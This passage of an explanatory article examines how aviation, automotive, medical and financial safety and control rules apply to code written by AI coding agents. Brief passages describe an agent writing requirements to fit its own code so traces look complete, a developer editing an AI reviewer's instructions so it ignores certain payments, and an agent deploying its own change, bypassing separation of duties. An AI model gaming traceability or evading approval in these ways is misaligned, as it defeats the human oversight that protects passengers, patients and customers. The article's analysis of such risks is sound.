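2. A payments engineer confirms the tiers. The combined release is Tier 3, because two of its parts are.
3. The agent submits each part separately, with a list of what it assumes about the others. The new retries stay switched off after the merge.
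4. The named approvers review their parts. If anyone edits a part afterwards, its approvals lapse.
5. A verifier that did not write the code tests the assembled version against the rules. The tests include a retry after 23 hours and one that reaches a different server. A Tier 3 approver checks the lists of assumptions against the combined diff.
6. A gate checks the provenance record for the exact version that the verifier tested. It blocks deployment if the record, an approval or a test result is missing.
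7. The release manager switches on retries for staff accounts for a day, then for 1% of customers for three days, 10% for another day, and finally everyone. If the monitor finds two charges with the same key, it switches retries off automatically, and staff refund the customer.

The head of payments also has to accept the risk of faults that these checks could miss. A fault that double-charges one payment in a million has only about a 3% chance of appearing during the three days at 1%. After the full release, it would happen about once a day, at €100 each time. She can reasonably sign for that risk if the monitor keeps running and staff can repay each customer the same day.

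## Safety standards and AI-written code

Makers of aircraft, cars, industrial plant and medical devices need most of their safety evidence before the first use, and safety standards set out what it must include. A bank, by contrast, can release a payment change to 1% of its customers and repay anyone it charges twice. The main safety standards predate coding agents, so manufacturers and regulators have to work out how to apply them to agent-written code.

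### How a standard builds assurance

Testing alone cannot show that software is safe enough for the most dangerous uses. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). At SIL 4, the highest, a safety function that runs continuously must have a dangerous failure less than once in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years, so nobody can test for it directly. Software also fails because someone made a mistake in it, not because it wears out. Standards therefore set requirements for how people specify, design and check the software, as well as how it behaves.

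Under most safety standards, engineers first decide how much harm a failure could do, which sets the software's level. The level determines the objectives the team must meet, such as confirming that the code agrees with its design. Traceability links each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. At higher levels, someone other than the author has to do more of the checking.

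*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of these links between requirements and code from automotive software. The comment above a function cites a numbered requirement that engine speed stay between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute, and the code reports an error outside that range. A reviewer can compare the code with the requirement, and a tester can try 799, 800, 6,000 and 6,001, without knowing who or what wrote the function.

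### DO-178C for aircraft

DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. Its European equivalent, ED-12C, has the same content. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to comply with airworthiness rules. A company that chooses this way must follow it in all applicable respects.

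| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to some of those on board | 69 | 18 |
| C | Much less safety margin or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Inconvenience or slightly more work | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only nine more objectives than Level C, but it requires independence for 25 more objectives than Level C does. Much of the extra assurance for the most dangerous software therefore comes from having someone other than the developer do the checks.

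Suppose an airliner has software that extends the ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift after landing. If they extended in flight, the aircraft could crash, so the software is Level A. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the team must trace in both directions between system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. The system requirement might be that the spoilers extend only after landing. The high-level requirement might define landing as both main wheels on the ground and the throttles at idle. The low-level requirements would state which sensors to read and how often.

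Tracing forwards, from requirements to code, shows whether the team forgot a requirement. Tracing backwards, from code to requirements, shows whether the code does anything that nobody asked for, which is a problem even if the code works correctly. A bank that traced its code backwards would have a good chance of noticing a refund change that also copied customers' names into a log file, because no requirement would explain those lines.

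**Derived requirements.** Some decisions come up only during design. Suppose the wheel sensors flicker at touchdown, so a programmer makes the software wait until the signal has been steady for 50 milliseconds. No system requirement mentions this wait. Under DO-178C it is a derived requirement, so the team must write it down, justify it and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second travels 3.5 metres in 50 milliseconds. If a coding agent chose 500 milliseconds instead, the aircraft would travel 35 metres before the spoilers began to extend. The assessors can judge whether that is acceptable only if someone tells them about it. On the 737 MAX, key officials did not know how far Boeing had extended a flight control function.

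An agent could weaken this check by writing the requirement after the code. *AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026) lists working out the purpose of existing code and writing requirements for it as useful jobs for AI, and this can help with old software that lacks documentation. But if an agent invents the 500-millisecond wait and then writes a requirement for it, every line will trace to a requirement and the wait may still be wrong. The trace is useful evidence only if a person judges each derived requirement on its merits.

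**Tests and coverage.** Under DO-178C, tests come from the requirements, and the team then measures how much of the code they exercised. At Level C the tests must run every statement. At Level B they must also make every decision come out both ways. At Level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The spoiler decision has three conditions and eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

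| Left wheels on ground | Right wheels on ground | Throttles idle | Spoilers should extend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

Coverage does not detect conditions that are missing from the code. If the agent left out the check on the right wheels, its code would contain only two conditions, and the team could reach full coverage without the third test. This matters for AI-written code because an agent that wrote tests from its own code would probably omit that test, while someone who wrote tests from the requirement would include it.

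At Level A, the team must also verify any processor instructions the compiler added that don't correspond to the source code. Torvalds's sarcastic comparison between AI and compilers works less well here, because makers of the most critical aircraft software don't fully trust the compiler's output.

**Independence** requires that someone other than the author verify an item. When an AI agent writes the code, the cautious reading is that the engineer who instructed it counts as the author. DO-178C also lets a tool do the verifier's work, so a team might propose a second AI as the independent check. The team would then need evidence that the second AI is reliable, and two AI models can miss the same faults.

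The FAA's circular has two further consequences for companies that use agents on older aircraft software. A company that modifies approved software must first analyse what the change affects and what to verify again. A company that still works under the previous version of the standard, DO-178B, may use its existing processes for new software only if it has not significantly changed those processes or its development environment. The circular doesn't mention AI, but a company that gives most of its coding to an agent would find it hard to argue that nothing significant had changed.

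### Cars, industrial plant and medical devices

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D. Engineers score each hazard for how severe the harm could be (severity, 1 to 3), how often the dangerous situation arises (exposure, 1 to 4) and how hard it is for the driver to avoid harm (controllability, 1 to 3). The standard assigns levels using a table, but adding the scores gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Sudden loss of braking on a busy road could score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. At ASIL D, whoever assesses the product's functional safety must be independent of the department that developed it.

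IEC 61508 gives less freedom over methods than DO-178C. Its tables list techniques and how strongly each is recommended at each SIL, and a team that leaves out a highly recommended one has to justify doing so. At SIL 4, a separate organisation should carry out the safety assessment.

IEC 62304 sorts medical device software into three classes. Class A software cannot cause injury, Class B can cause minor injury, and Class C can cause serious injury or death. An insulin pump's dose calculation would normally be Class C, for which the manufacturer must document the design of every software unit. The standard also has rules for "software of unknown provenance", which includes ready-made components not developed for the device. The manufacturer must state what it needs from each component and examine its published list of known faults. These requirements apply to any such component a coding agent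 adds to the pump's software, even if the agent's description of the change doesn't mention it.

### Checking the output or qualifying the tool

Under these standards, a manufacturer can treat everything an AI tool produces as untrusted and verify it as if a new employee had written it. Alternatively, it can qualify the tool, which means producing formal evidence that the tool is reliable enough for the manufacturer to reduce or omit those checks. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) states that an aircraft software team must qualify a tool if it relies on the tool's output without full manual verification.

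The European Union's aviation safety agency took the same approach to AI in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). It wrote that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification", but that an organisation relying on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The statement covers AI-based tools used by approved aviation organisations in general and does not name coding agents. EASA offered the paper as a contribution to international discussion, so it shows the agency's thinking but is not a new rule.

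Reading the diff would not meet the "fully and independently" standard, since reviewers often accept wrong code, especially when it is complex. For the spoiler software, full verification would mean meeting all 71 objectives, 30 of them independently. The agent saves time on writing the code, and perhaps on drafting the tests and documents. If writing code took 15% of a project's effort and an agent did all of it, the other 85% would remain. That may explain why companies would like to qualify AI tools and drop some of the checks.

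DO-330, the companion standard on tool qualification, has five levels, from TQL-1 (the most demanding) to TQL-5. The level depends on how critical the software is and on what could go wrong if the tool fails. *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, by the testing-tool vendor LDRA, sets out the three criteria and the resulting levels.

| What could go wrong | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
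|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool could put an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Tool could miss an error, and the team also drops other checks because of it | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Tool could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

If a team let an agent write the spoiler code and did not verify the result, the agent would need qualification at TQL-1. An AI reviewer that replaced a human code review would need only TQL-5, because it could miss a fault but not create one. If the team also dropped some tests because the AI reviewer had found no faults, the reviewer would need TQL-4.

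### Why a language model is hard to qualify

To qualify a tool under DO-330, a team needs a specification of what the tool should do and where its limits are, a plan for verifying it, a process for reporting and resolving faults, and controls that make developers use the qualified version. *ESBMC* (2026) lists these requirements for a program that checks code mathematically, and describes qualification as the most significant work remaining. It recommends qualifying a fixed version with no new features and continuing development on a separate, unqualified one, as AbsInt did with its code analyser Astrée and AdaCore did with its GNAT Pro compiler.

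A language model, the kind of AI behind coding agents, fits these demands badly. A programming language's definition determines what a compiler's output should mean, but no comparable document defines the right code for "extend the spoilers after landing". Charrier, who works for the software company Wind River, adds that a model's results are probabilistic, while a qualified tool is expected to behave predictably. He also asks how the developer trained the model and whether anyone can estimate its rates of false alarms and missed errors or explain its decisions. He concludes that people must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

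A team could solve part of this by running a fixed model on its own computers with the randomness turned off, so that the same request always produces the same code. But a small change to the request might produce very different code, so success on one request would be weak evidence that the next would succeed.

It is hard to show statistically that an agent is reliable enough. To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than one change in 10,000 wrong, a team would have to check about 30,000 changes and find no mistakes, by the same arithmetic as for the bank's rare double charge. Those changes would have to resemble the team's future work, and someone would need a reliable way to recognise every mistake. The team would have to start again whenever the vendor released a new model.

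TQL-5 is a more realistic goal than TQL-1 because it mainly requires a team to show that the tool meets its stated purpose. TQL-1 requires evidence of how the developer built the tool, with about the same rigour as for Level A software. A narrow AI reviewer with measured error rates might eventually reach TQL-5, but a general coding agent seems unlikely to reach TQL-1 under the present rules.

It is more practical to qualify the tools that check the agent's code than to qualify the agent itself. A qualified analyser can check every version for the same faults, whoever wrote it. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes something similar for cars. AI tools would design the software, write code and tests, and review the results, while conventional measures such as static analysis (automatic checks that don't run the code) and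 test coverage would validate their output. Only a few steps would need a person. Slotosch acknowledges that the proposal is mainly theoretical. Static analysis and test coverage would also do little to catch a misread requirement, so a person would still have to approve the requirements.

### Tool confidence levels and NVIDIA's AI reviewers

ISO 26262 classifies tools somewhat differently, based on how likely the rest of the process is to catch their errors. A tool has impact TI1 if it cannot introduce or hide an error in safety-related work, and TI2 if it can. The team then rates the chance of preventing or detecting such an error from TD1 (high) to TD3 (low). Tools rated TI1 or TD1 get tool confidence level 1 (TCL1) and need no qualification. A TI2 tool gets TCL2 if rated TD2 and TCL3 if rated TD3.

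A coding agent is TI2 because it can introduce errors. The same agent could be TCL1 in a company that tests its output thoroughly and TCL3 in one that merges it unread, so a TCL1 rating doesn't show that a tool is good.

NVIDIA expects to classify one of its AI tools this way. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, presented June 2026) describes AI reviewers for DriveOS, the company's operating system for vehicles. They review software requirements rather than code, checking whether the requirements are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down from higher-level ones. The AI cannot edit the requirements, and an engineer decides what to do about each finding. NVIDIA wants the reviewers to be well established before it lets AI generate such documents, so that they can act as a safety net.

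The engineers divided the tool's work into eight phases and examined how an error in each could spread. Five phases are ordinary deterministic software, two are mixed, and one relies mostly on a language model. The main risks they identified in that phase were false alarms, which could lead an engineer to make an unnecessary or harmful correction, and missed faults, which could survive until late in development. They set the tool to miss as few faults as possible and accepted more false alarms.

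They rated the tool TI2, because it can hide an error, and TD1, because they expect the tool's design, the workflow and later development steps to catch its mistakes. They therefore expect a classification of TCL1. They also specify that the tool's findings may be used as evidence that the requirements are adequate, but never as the only evidence.

The TD1 rating depends on engineers still reviewing the requirements properly themselves. Di Miscio and Saracino recognise that missed faults can lead to complacency, but they also justify the tool by arguing that people would need tens of thousands of working days to compare the tens of millions of pairs of documents. If people can't compare most of those pairs, the AI will be the only reviewer of many of them, and only later work such as testing could reveal what it missed. That makes TD1 harder to defend for those pairs, though the tool may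 still be a clear improvement because nobody would have compared them before. The presentation gives no measured detection rates, so it doesn't show how often the reviewers miss a fault.

### AI inside a product and AI that writes its code

Much of the new work on AI and safety concerns AI that runs inside a product. Suppose a car uses a trained model to recognise pedestrians and an ordinary program to apply the brakes. The model's behaviour comes from its training data, and engineers can't trace each part of it to a requirement, so it needs new kinds of evidence. If a coding agent wrote the braking program, engineers could still read, trace and test it like any other. They would need the usual evidence for the program, and would also have to decide how far to trust the agent.

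The best-known new aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, covers AI inside aircraft and ground systems. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that it was still a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December. EASA's proposed specifications of November 2025 and its draft guidance of June 2026 also mainly concern AI-based systems in aviation. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers AI in vehicles but expressly gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, so it does not explain how to check code from an agent.

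The planned scope of ISO/IEC TS 22440 includes using AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions", according to *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's entry for Part 1. Manufacturers would apply the specification together with their industry's existing safety standard. *AI-based Tooling*, a June 2026 workshop presentation from ELISA, a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems, describes the specification as a draft and points to an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's listing, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. ISO/IEC's 2024 report of the same title, TR 5469, discussed AI as a development tool but described methods without setting requirements. The appendix could therefore become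 the first widely used set of rules for AI tools in safety work, though the committee can still change it.

European railways are further along with guidance on AI-written code, although it adds no new requirements. *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment to the rail software standard EN 50716, went out for comment in April 2026. A table in the existing standard restricts AI in the architecture of safety functions, and some readers could think it also restricts AI coding tools. The amendment would clarify that the table does not directly apply to support tools or to producing source code. It also advises teams to record the versions of any models and data that a tool relies on, and to consider keeping local copies in case the vendor withdraws or changes the tool. Publication is planned for April 2027.

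In the United States, the FAA's main circular on aircraft software dates from 2017, and its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes how the agency plans to assure AI technology and introduce it safely. Neither sets rules for code written by AI agents. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recognises IEC 62304. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software covers AI functions in the device itself. Until regulators publish something more specific, manufacturers have to apply the ordinary rules on verification and tools.

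### The AUMOVIO pilot

In an October 2026 paper, Zinovyeva and colleagues describe a trial at AUMOVIO, a German supplier of vehicle electronics. They built a coding assistant with separate tools to generate, edit and verify C and C++ code. Six of the eight researchers worked on it at Amazon Web Services, whose platform hosts the assistant's models, and the other two work at AUMOVIO. The assistant can run the verification tool itself, but developers can also run it on any code at any time. The researchers argue that a check the assistant can skip is not reliable.

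The researchers collected more than 6,000 functions from AUMOVIO's production software, each with the requirements it had to meet, and kept 822 of them for evaluation. Some models received the company's rules and the relevant requirements in the prompt. Others also received further training (fine-tuning) on AUMOVIO's code. They then counted how often each function broke rules inspired by the automotive coding standards MISRA and AUTOSAR.

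| Author of the code | C coding rules | C architecture rules | C++ coding rules | C++ architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B with prompts only | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned on selected code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with prompts only | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

The figures are average violations per function. Every model scored better on C code than the engineers whose code was already in production vehicles, but the researchers examined the code and concluded that this result was misleading. The checker searches for patterns in the text, such as a test that a pointer (a reference to a place in memory) is valid before the code uses it. The models added such tests everywhere. Engineers often left them out because another function had already made the check, which the checker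 couldn't detect. Unnecessary tests take up memory and make it harder to predict how long the code will take to run. The models had also received the rules that the checker used to score them.

Nine developers then used the assistant for two weeks on their own production work and completed a survey. Four used it daily and four rarely. The verification tool received four of the ten selections for most-used tool and the other two tools received three each, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers put more weight on the fact that developers also ran the verification tool on code written by people. One developer reported that the assistant's code always followed the rules, and five reported that it did most of the time. Six of eight preferred the prompt-only version, possibly because it usually responded faster.

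The study reports no compilation rates or test results for the generated code, and it did not check whether functions met their requirements. It also did not record how much of the code developers committed. The pilot therefore shows that some automotive engineers find on-demand checking useful, but not that the assistant makes vehicles safer or cheaper to certify.

Zinovyeva and colleagues write that letting developers run the check preserves independence. This takes the decision away from the agent, but the developer who asked for the code still checks it. For an ASIL D function, a manufacturer would need more separation than that.

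### Can AI-written code meet IEC 61508?

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a July 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, system safety specialist Peter Ladkin (2025) wrote that IEC 61508 has more than 50 documentation requirements for software. He said an AI might claim to have met them all, but no person would take the claim seriously. He applied the same argument to DO-178C and ISO 26262, and added that, as far as he knew, none of these standards provides for code generated by a language model.

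The usual argument is that standards judge the evidence for software, not who wrote it. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) points out that safety-critical industries already let engineers use tools with uncertified inner workings, provided that qualified people verify the output within an approved process. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) describes a set of verification tools that can check code from both people and language models. In early trials on one vehicle module, code from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o compiled and passed the checks on coding rules, but the tool ran out of time before it could prove that the code behaved as required.

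An assessor has little reason to reject a braking function's code because an agent wrote it, if the function has approved requirements, complete traceability and independent tests. The lack of a provision for AI-written code does not prohibit it either, because the rules on unqualified tools already cover output that a team verifies in full.

Ladkin's objection is stronger when applied to the development process. Standards require records of planning, reviews and decisions because nobody can test software for 11,400 years, and those records can't be recovered from finished code. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), which proposes a system for verifying AI-generated safety-critical code, accepts this limit. Its results count as evidence towards certification, which also requires process evidence, independence, tool qualification, version control and a check that the requirements are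 right.

An agent could produce 50 plausible documents in an afternoon, so the number of documents is a poor test of compliance. A hazard analysis written to fit finished code may leave out the hazards that the code ignores. *AI as Consumer and Participant* observes that engineers already tend to reconstruct their reasons shortly before certification. Agents make that easier, but they could also help end the habit if teams use them to record each decision when it is made.

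*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) warns against rejecting AI tools without good reason as well as against relying on them too much. It classifies uses by how much the AI does on its own, how much harm a mistake could do and how easily people can inspect the result. By these criteria, drafting trace links for an engineer to check is a much more suitable use of an agent than deciding how long the spoilers should wait. An agent can also draft the review forms that IEC 61508 calls for, but the forms are evidence only if qualified people carried out the reviews.

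## Financial controls and AI-written code

Accountants worry that a faulty or dishonest software change will divert money or make a company's accounts wrong. Financial rules therefore concentrate on who authorised a change, who tested it, who put it into use and what evidence remains. They give much less detail than DO-178C on how to show that the code is correct.

### How finance controls a software change

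Someone responsible for payments would first authorise, in writing, the work on the €2 transfer fee refund. Staff would then test the change in a copy of the live system, and the payments team would accept the results. A person other than the developer would approve the change, and another person, or an automatic process that the developer cannot alter, would deploy it. The bank would keep the request, test results, approval and deployment log so that an auditor could match them to the version in use.

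Separation of duties means dividing these tasks so that no one person can complete all of them. It began as a defence against fraud. A developer who could write and deploy code alone might divert one cent from each of a million daily payments and collect €10,000 a day. If a colleague has to approve the code, the developer can do this only if the colleague is complicit or careless. Separation can also catch honest mistakes, but only if the second person looks for them.

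Auditors care about change control because it lets them rely on calculations they cannot check one by one. Suppose the bank charges its €2 fee five million times a year. An auditor can test the calculation on each kind of transfer and then rely on it for the rest of the year, provided nobody changes it without proper control. Under US audit standards, she may not have to repeat the test the following year if the calculation is unchanged and the controls over changes, access and operations still work. Coding agents make changes more frequent, so each test stays valid for less time.

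Auditors often test the change controls by checking a sample of changes. Suppose a bank made 1,000 changes in a year and 20 of them skipped approval.

Chance that a random sample of 25 includes none of the 20 ≈ 0.98²⁵ ≈ 60%

If agents raise the total to 8,000 changes and 2% still skip approval, the sample is just as likely to miss the unapproved changes, but there are now 160 of them. Approvals and deployments already leave electronic records, so a bank can check every deployment for a matching approval instead of sampling.

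### What executives certify under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It covers companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, including foreign banks with shares listed in the United States. The Act affects software through its requirements for internal control over financial reporting, although it has no rules about code itself. Internal control here means the procedures that give reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are reliable. If ledger software produces those accounts, the procedures include control over changes to that software.

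Section 302 requires the chief executive and the finance chief to each sign a certification with every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the controls, give their conclusions about them, and confirm that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by staff with a significant role in the controls. The company itself must disclose significant changes to its controls, so a bank that hands most of its ledger coding to agents should consider whether that is a significant change.

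Section 404 requires management to assess the controls every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must give an opinion on them. Management cannot conclude that the controls are effective if it finds a material weakness. This is a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material error in the accounts.

Both executives certify that a system is in place to stop large errors from reaching the accounts, not that the refund code is correct, and they rely on other people's approvals to do so. Accountants often start from about 5% of profit when deciding whether an error is "material", though smaller errors can count if they hide a loss or a fraud. For a bank with a profit of €500 million, that is €25 million, or 12.5 million wrong €2 refunds. An auditor might therefore not treat a fault that overcharged 100,000 customers as material.

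Most companies assess their controls against a framework from COSO, a committee of five US accounting and auditing bodies. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies that framework to AI. It distinguishes between relying on an AI system's output as evidence that a control works and using the output without relying on it. For example, a company relies on the output if AI matches accounting entries to their supporting documents and a manager approves them from that output alone. The company is using the output without relying on it if someone repeats all or a sample of the matches and documents the review.

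The same test applies to code review. A bank relies on an AI reviewer if the person who approves a change reads only the AI's verdict. Under the guidance, the bank should then document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain its sampling and how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. If the approver reviews the code herself, the bank may need less evidence about the AI. But a busy approver can start reading only the verdict without telling anyone, and the approval record may look the same.

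COSO says ordinary change management remains necessary, so AI-written ledger code still needs the usual authorisation, testing and approval. Its guidance on generative AI is voluntary and does not repeat existing guidance on change management. The audit firm Deloitte, in *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, recommends treating the generative AI guidance as an extension of the existing framework, "not as a prescriptive rulebook", and agreeing early with auditors on what evidence will be enough.

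### When one person directs the agent and approves its work

Suppose a developer tells an agent to write the refund change, then approves the result. The system records the agent's account as the author and the developer as the approver. A gate that requires two different accounts will let the change through, although only one person took part. That developer could have told the agent to divert money, and nobody else would have had a chance to object.

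When an agent writes the code, the developer who reviews it acts as a second reader and may notice slips, such as a missing check for duplicates. The review is a weak check on a misread policy, because the developer may share the agent's misreading, and it is no check on fraud. COSO gives a programmer who uses AI to write code, "which they then review", as an example of people working with AI, but does not present that review as sufficient approval.

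Separation of duties concerns who has control, so having an AI review AI-written code does not provide it if the same developer controls the instructions for both. If the reviewer takes its instructions from a file in the same codebase, for example, the developer may be able to edit that file and tell the reviewer to ignore certain payments. Using another company's model as the reviewer does not help if the developer controls that one too. A fresh session of the same model can still find faults that the first session missed, as Sion and April's experiment showed.

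COSO recommends separating the authority to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its output. For code review, this means that someone other than the developer should own the AI reviewer's instructions, and that changes to those instructions also need approval.

| Arrangement | Can one person get a dishonest change into use? | Can one misreading of the request pass every check? |
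|---|---|---|
| The developer directs the agent and approves its work | Yes | Yes |
| An AI reviewer is added, but the developer can edit its instructions | Yes | Yes, though it may catch other mistakes |
| Another team controls the AI reviewer, which can block the change | Only by getting the change past the reviewer | Yes, if the reviewer sees only the developer's request |
| A colleague who did not direct the agent checks the change against bank policy | Only if the colleague misses it or helps | Less likely |

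The table applies only if nobody can deploy code without passing these checks. An agent with a developer's full access may be able to write a change and deploy it in one session, which removes the separation between writing and deploying. The simplest remedy is to count the person who instructed the agent as the author at the gate. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who invoked an agent is often the only person to examine its code, so this rule would affect many changes.

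A small team may not have enough people to separate every task. It can partly compensate by having someone outside the team compare deployments with authorised requests each week. This check finds a dishonest change only after it has been deployed, so it suits reporting software better than a payment system.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a faulty software deployment. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled. No AI was involved, but the case shows how several different approvals can be missing or lack substance at the same time.

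Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was filled. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move.

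In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace the Power Peg function and reuse the flag that switched it on. From 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on SMARS's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the deployment, and no written procedure required anyone to. The staged installation did not expose the mistake because the retail programme only began on 1 August.

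That morning, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders when it should have stopped. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell.

Staff had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 until the opening, Knight's systems sent employees 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers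 where it had been installed correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC had adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders above set credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls and procedures comply with the rule. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

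Knight's chief executive had signed a certification in March 2012 stating that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, rather than that its controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed, but still found the certification defective. A report he received before signing, which included certifications from eight senior employees, contained a similar error. He and the eight employees all believed that Knight complied.

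The SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate since at least July 2011, so even a correctly worded certification would have been wrong. Knight had never considered in its reviews what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The eight supporting signatures added little assurance because they were based on those same reviews.

The table lists what a sound approval would have had to establish at each point. Knight did not require some of these approvals.

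| Decision | What the approver would have had to establish |
|---|---|
| Move the counter in 2005 | Power Peg still stopped when an order was full, or nobody could switch it on |
| Reuse the Power Peg flag | No code still in use would respond to the flag in the old way |
| Complete the deployment | All eight servers had the new code and none had the old |
| Start trading on 1 August | Staff had explained the error messages, and automatic limits would stop a runaway router |
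| Remove the new code | The version left behind was safe for orders that carried the flag |
| Certify the controls | The controls met the rule, including when SMARS itself failed |

A reviewer who read only the new code could have approved it correctly, since it worked on seven servers, but would have had no evidence about the eighth. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have prevented the losses. The second technician would have had to inspect each server rather than just sign a form saying the first had finished. A program can now do this check in seconds by comparing the version on every server, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

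Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders. A team that responds to a mistake by an AI agent by adding one line to the agent's prompt may likewise be fixing one problem without asking whether similar ones remain.

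### European rules on trading and resilience

The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, RTS 6, is a binding regulation for investment firms that trade by computer program, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. Under the UK text, *General Organisational Requirements*, a person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment or any substantial update of a trading algorithm that leads to orders. A designated person must also review every proposed material change to the live trading environment, in a depth proportionate to its size. Firms must test outside the live environment and set limits on prices, order values and positions before deployment.

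For each material change to the software, the firm must record when it happened, what it was, "the person that has made the change" and the person who approved it. An AI agent is not a person, so a firm would probably name the developer who instructed it. The article does not expressly require the approver to be someone else, so a record could be complete with one developer in both roles, though supervisors might still object to the firm's governance.

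The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's securities markets authority, ESMA, gives national regulators guidance on applying these rules. According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a material change includes anything that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. On this reading, adding one zero to an order limit counts, while an agent's 10,000-line tidy-up might not, though someone has to establish that it leaves behaviour unchanged. The briefing also discusses AI in trading, but ESMA describes the briefing as non-binding.

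RTS 6 also has protections that do not depend on an approver being right. Firms must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. They must also have throttles, which switch off a trading system after a set number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated employee turns it back on. A throttle would have helped Knight more than cancellation, because millions of its orders had already been executed.

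The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers a much wider range of software. It has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. Article 9 requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their computer systems in a controlled way. The detailed rules, in Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, also require firms to keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them. Firms may approve emergency changes afterwards, but must still document and reassess them.

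This independence requirement is the clearest binding rule on developers approving an agent's work. DORA does not mention coding agents, but a developer who tells an agent what to build and then merges the result is plausibly both requesting and implementing the change, so someone independent should approve it. The rule refers to functions rather than named individuals, which gives firms some freedom in how they arrange this. Some small firms have simpler requirements.

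### Guidance from 2026

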